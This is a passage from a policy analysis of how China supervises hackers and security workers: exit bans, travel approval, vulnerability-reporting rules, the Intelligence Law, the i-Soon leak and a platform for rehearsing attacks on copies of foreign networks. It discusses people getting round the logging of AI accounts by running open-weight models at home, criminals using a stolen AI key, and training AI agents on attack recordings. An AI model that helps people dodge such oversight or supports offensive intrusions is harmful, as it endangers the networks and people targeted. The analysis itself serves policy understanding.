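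The MSS had meanwhile warned developers about relay services that resell foreign models. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, describes the ministry's concerns as privacy breaches and illicit trade in data. The warning was advisory and concerned harm that relays might do to their customers.

The government also requires some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval to travel abroad, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Officials choose them for their importance to the country rather than their rank. By late September, some executives' spouses and children needed approval too, according to Bloomberg's sources as relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

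Those instructions are separate from the State Council's new exit rules, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments ban citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for these bans, but limits the others it creates to three years. The lawyers Song and Guan conclude that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. If so, the approval list for AI staff needs some other legal basis. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders won't know how officials use this "wide remit" until there are cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China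 imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

| Control | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs kept for six months | Law | Investigating incidents |
| Reading staff's prompts and files | Company practice, permitted by law | Protecting the company |
| OpenClaw restrictions | Official notices, largely unpublished | Preventing leaks and damage |
| Alibaba's ban on Claude Code | Company practice | Preventing leaks |
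| Warning about relay services | Official advice | Preventing leaks |
| Exit ban after a breach of export rules | Law | Keeping technology in China |
| Travel approval for selected AI staff | Instructions to individuals | Keeping technology and talent in China |

Some of these controls may stop staff from attacking other people, though none is mainly meant to. If Lin's firm moves him from Claude Code to a Chinese tool, his employer may be able to read his requests, and the tool's provider has to report crimes it discovers. But Anthropic can no longer catch him.

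Requiring hackers to get permission to travel abroad may even protect them from arrest, because foreign police mostly have to wait for a Chinese suspect to leave China. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at a Milan airport in July 2025 on American charges that he had hacked for the MSS's Shanghai bureau.

### Whether monitored staff are easily caught

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. Few private employers guard their secrets more carefully. Between 2022 and 2025 he copied at least eight exploit components from Trenchant's secure network to a portable drive and sold them to a Russian broker. According to American prosecutors, the broker promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and paid about $1.3 million, and his employer lost $35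 million. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026.

Williams had full access to the network, and when the company noticed a leak, he oversaw its internal investigation. The first premise assumes that someone independent watches each employee, which is hardest to arrange for the senior people who can do the most damage.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) offers a fairer test because it audits its staff's searches. In 2013 its inspector general, George Ellard, told a senator that staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems in 12 confirmed cases since 2003. One man looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and a routine review found the searches four days later. Another monitored the phone numbers of nine foreign women over about five years. The agency found out only because a woman he was involved with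 suspected he was listening to her calls and reported him.

Twelve cases in a decade is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff. Audits probably deter much casual snooping, but the second man's case shows that they can miss years of misuse, so the true number is probably higher.

AI should make supervision inside the office more effective. Lin's employer can have a model read every prompt he writes, which a human security team could never do. A company's AI account can also be limited to approved tasks and targets, so that an agent testing a client's network can't access a delivery company's.

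But Lin's employer doesn't supervise him at home. He can rent a server in the evening, install an open-weight model and attack the delivery company without touching his work laptop. His employer would notice only if he used its exploits.

Even a logged account may identify the wrong person. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal group who stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and probing another business.

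### Whether people who are easily caught stop hacking

Research on monitoring at work gives mixed support to the second premise. *Cleaning House* (Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that flagged suspicious transactions by waiters. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those with the software to those still without it. Identifiable theft fell by about 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by about 7%, much more than the thefts had cost, and the researchers think that staff who could no longer steal put more effort into selling.

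Chase Thiel and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Stripped of Agency*. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees, and those under surveillance reported more rule-breaking, such as stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. People who already break rules may attract more surveillance, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 employees a task on which they could cheat and told half that they were being monitored. The monitored half cheated more, and the researchers think this was because they also felt less responsible for their behaviour. The effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly.

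Both results can be right, because the restaurant software looked for one kind of theft and made it much riskier, while the experiment tested monitoring in general. A meta-analysis by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of employees and found a correlation of only about 0.09 between electronic monitoring and harmful behaviour at work. Monitoring would therefore account for less than 1% of the differences in behaviour. On average, then, it has little effect on employees' honesty in either direction.

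An older field experiment helps explain why averages hide differences between workers. Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a telephone fundraising company appeared to check its callers' claims about donations. Many callers cheated more when the checks seemed weaker, but a substantial share didn't change their behaviour. How callers responded depended partly on how they thought the company treated them.

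None of these studies involved hackers. The restaurant software monitors waiters at work, which is where they steal, but a hacker can also use his skills at home. The restaurant result therefore applies best to the theft of an employer's exploits or the misuse of its AI account, and hardly at all to an attack that Lin launches from his bedroom.

Two American security professionals, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, were each sentenced to four years for ransomware attacks. Goldberg managed responses to break-ins at the security company Sygnia, and Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims at DigitalMint. In 2023 they attacked several American businesses, including a medical device maker in Florida that paid them about $1.2 million. They did so despite knowing well how investigators trace such attacks. Prosecutors did not accuse their employers of taking part.

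Hackers can also commit crimes alongside approved work. Anthropic reports that one ShinyHunters affiliate claimed he had collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he also broke into and extorted.

A deeper problem with the second premise is that it assumes hackers who are caught will be punished. A well-connected hacker may not worry about being caught. In September 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against five Chinese members of the group APT41 over intrusions at more than 100 companies. Three of them held senior positions at Chengdu 404, a security company. The group spied on governments and pro-democracy activists, but also used ransomware, hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency and stole virtual goods from video game companies.

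According to the indictment, one of the three, Jiang Lizhi, told an associate that his ties to the MSS would protect him unless something very big happened, and the two agreed to stop hacking targets inside China. Jiang may have been boasting, and no court has tested the charges. But the agreement is what one would expect from a man who feared only the police at home.

The American security company FireEye had described the group's two kinds of work a year earlier in *Double Dragon* (2019). It found that the group mostly attacked game companies late at night, while its espionage took place closer to Chinese working hours, and concluded that the hackers were moonlighting, sometimes with malware normally reserved for spying. In December 2022 the US Secret Service said that APT41 had stolen at least $20 million in American pandemic relief. Working for the state had not kept these hackers out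 of private crime, whether or not their sponsors approved of the thefts.

### Software flaws and the 48-hour rule

China also supervises what security workers discover. In July 2021 the CAC, the industry ministry (MIIT) and the police ministry issued rules on software flaws, and the rules took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must send MIIT the details within 48 hours, including the affected versions and the flaw's technical features.

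The rules also restrict the people who find flaws. Lin may not sell a flaw illegally or publish a tool made to exploit it. He normally may not disclose it before the maker has a repair ready, and he may not give an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. The rules encourage him to report flaws to MIIT but don't require it. But if he tells a Chinese manufacturer, the manufacturer's 48 hours begin.

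These rules should reduce some private hacking, because a researcher who sells a zero-day to a criminal now breaks a specific rule, and a flaw that the maker knows about is more likely to be repaired. But a repair often takes weeks, and Google's researchers usually give a maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Until the repair is made, MIIT holds a description of a flaw that can still be used to attack everyone who uses the product.

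Since September 2026, Europe's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours, but only about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule allows more time but also covers flaws that no attacker has found, which are the most valuable to a spy.

Officials take the duty to report flaws seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used inside many other programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. MIIT learned of the flaw about two weeks later from someone else. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, even though the 48-hour rule applies to makers and Alibaba had not made Log4j.

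Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that MIIT shares them with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners with access to such reports include the MSS's Beijing bureau, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the security company Topsec. The university and Topsec both have past links to military hacking. The MSS also runs its own flaw database. In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future found that this database was slow to publish flaws that Chinese hackers were using. It later found that the database's staff had changed the dates on at least 267 entries to hide the delays.

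The evidence that the MSS can get the reports is good, but the evidence that it uses them to attack people is more indirect. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers in China were using more zero-days and thought that the new rules were a likely reason, but hackers elsewhere were using more too. In an earlier and more specific case, a researcher won $200,000 in November 2018 at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest in Chengdu, for a way to take over an iPhone. Before Apple repaired the flaws two months later, somebody used a nearly identical exploit to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Eugenio Benincasa's *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024) also cites leaked messages in which a contractor's staff discussed how exploits from the contest passed to the police ministry.

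AI makes this reporting matter more because it finds flaws much faster. If an agent finds a dozen real flaws a month in Chinese products, their makers have a dozen reports to send to MIIT. This helps defenders if the makers repair the flaws quickly, but if they are slow, whoever reads the reports gets a free supply of zero-days found by other people.

### The duty to assist intelligence work

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law gives the state another way to obtain what Lin knows. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep the secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

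An MSS officer could therefore ask Lin's employer for an exploit, a copy of its AI agent or the records of its tests on a client's network. The law also requires agencies to respect individual rights and stay within their powers, so in principle the employer could refuse a request that went beyond the law. But it has no independent court where it could challenge a secret request, and its licences, contracts and executives all depend on the government's goodwill.

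Western governments also compel companies to help. American law lets intelligence agencies order communications companies to assist with surveillance of foreigners abroad, and the companies can challenge an order before a special court. These orders cover only certain kinds of company and help, whereas the Chinese duty applies to everybody and Article 7 doesn't define its limits.

The law lets officials demand help from Chinese security workers, but that doesn't mean all of them hack for the MSS. We can't tell from the law how often officials use this power. They may seldom need it, because many companies offer the same help for money.

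### i-Soon and the American charges

In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They included contracts, price lists, product manuals and years of staff messages, in which employees complained about low pay. The customers were mostly local offices of the police and the MSS. According to The New York Times, one local government in south-western China paid a little under $15,000 for access to a Vietnamese traffic police website. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, which is good evidence that the files were genuine.

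In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. They said the company billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and had dealt with at least 43 police and MSS bureaus. It also taught police officers to hack and sold them software that automated parts of an attack, such as sending deceptive emails and cloning websites. The same day, prosecutors announced charges against two other men, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, whom they accused of years of hacking for profit. They said Zhou had sold stolen data through i-Soon.

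I-Soon allegedly often hacked on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards. This is the most important allegation for the supervision argument, because no officer had ordered those intrusions. They began as private hacking and became state hacking when a bureau bought the data. With dozens of bureaus as possible customers, an ambitious contractor had good reason to break into any foreign ministry it could and then look for a buyer.

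The defendants are in China, so they may never be tried. But the leaked files appeared a year before the charges and describe much the same business, which makes the main allegations credible.

Suppose Lin's firm is a contractor of this kind with 100 employees. Without supervision, five of them would rob companies in the evenings, and supervision stops three of those five. If 40 of the 100 spend their working days breaking into foreign networks, the firm still adds far more offensive use than it prevents. Its managers may watch those 40 very closely to check that they meet their targets.

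### A platform for rehearsing attacks

Another leak shows in detail how workers are supervised when their job is hacking. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* describes files about Expedition Cloud, a training platform built by the Chinese security company CyberPeace. Hackers use it to practise on copies of real foreign networks, including those of power and transport systems. The documents describe the targets as China's main opponents in the direction of the South China Sea and Indochina.

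In an exercise, a reconnaissance team maps the copied network and finds possible ways in. An attack team then chooses one and carries out the operation. The platform records network traffic, system activity and the operators' decisions, so supervisors can replay the whole attack and compare it with other attempts.

NetAskari published the first account of these files in *Critical strike*. In its brief, the client asked for capacity for 300 users and for 200 outside servers that would relay traffic. It also asked for a system that could recognise "malicious behavior" internally, and it named network equipment from Cisco, Fortinet, WatchGuard and Juniper as targets. The plans put the most sensitive data on an inner network and include devices that let data pass in only one direction.

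The two accounts differ on who ordered the platform. NetAskari names the Ministry of Public Security, partly because the files include a contact list for one of its research departments and an internet address once linked to the police in Sichuan. The Record says the documents don't name the client, and the experts it consulted thought that several state bodies could have ordered the platform. The photographed brief has no letterhead or signature, so the more cautious reading is better. Those experts, including Cary of the security company SentinelOne, were highly confident that the files are authentic and saw no plausible customer except the Chinese state.

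The Record and NetAskari also differ slightly on what the platform is for. The Record stresses that the documents give defenders no specified role in the operations, while NetAskari describes a diagram that lists exercises between attackers and defenders among the platform's uses. The platform could train both. Such training grounds are common in China, and CSET had already described two where people practise on industrial control systems. Expedition Cloud is unusual because it includes copies of foreign networks.

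The evidence about AI is weaker than some summaries suggest, because nobody has published evidence that anyone trained a model on the platform's recordings. Martin wrote in September that the platform could potentially train AI to support attacks, but this is an inference from its design, which dates from around 2021, before ChatGPT. The experts reasoned that detailed records of successful and failed attacks would be excellent for teaching a model which route to choose. Allar Vallaots, who helps to run a NATO exercise ground in Estonia, compared such a system to a chess computer. This is plausible, and it would give the state a capability that others couldn't get by downloading an open-weight model.

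If someone trains an AI agent on the complete logs that managers use to catch disloyal employees, supervision will directly increase offensive use, because the agent would learn to do the work that loyal employees do.

The leak also shows how such supervision fails. CyberPeace had designed one-way data links to keep secrets from getting out, but one of the platform's developers had project files on a home computer that he shared with his wife, and several kinds of malware had infected it. The malware apparently copied the files to an unprotected server, where outsiders found them.

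### The best case for supervision

Supervision would work best if the strongest tools were available only at work. Anthropic, for example, gives Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and their staff can't take a copy home. If Lin could get such a model only through an employer's logged account, private misuse would leave a record with both his employer and the provider. A conviction would also end his career. This protection lasts only while open-weight models are clearly worse, which is currently a matter of months.

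A government can order the hackers it supervises to stop, which it can't do with criminals it doesn't know. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), FireEye counted break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected were based in China or otherwise served Chinese interests. These fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. The fall began a year before Xi's 2015 promise to Obama about trade secrets, and FireEye attributed it to several causes, including military reforms and American pressure. Some groups had probably become harder to detect. Still, the figures suggest that political decisions can reduce state hacking considerably, and more quickly than any rule for model providers has reduced private hacking.

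The same control can protect people and companies in China if contractors know their sponsors will tolerate attacks on Vietnam but not on Guangzhou. The Changsha group's attacks on Chinese victims show that this protection is incomplete, though Anthropic didn't establish that the group worked for the state.

Beijing denies having any such hackers. When Britain accused Chinese companies of helping attacks on critical infrastructure, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China "stands against hacking and fights such activities in accordance with the law". In October 2025 the MSS in turn accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. The United States does hack foreign networks, and Trenchant's business depended on it.

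China's police do prosecute hackers, so the second half of Guo's statement is partly true. But the denial as a whole is hard to reconcile with i-Soon's contracts or with a training platform that simulates foreign power grids. China's embassy in London did not answer The Record's questions about the platform. The denial also makes it hard for the government to agree with other countries on how to supervise state hackers, because China claims to have none.
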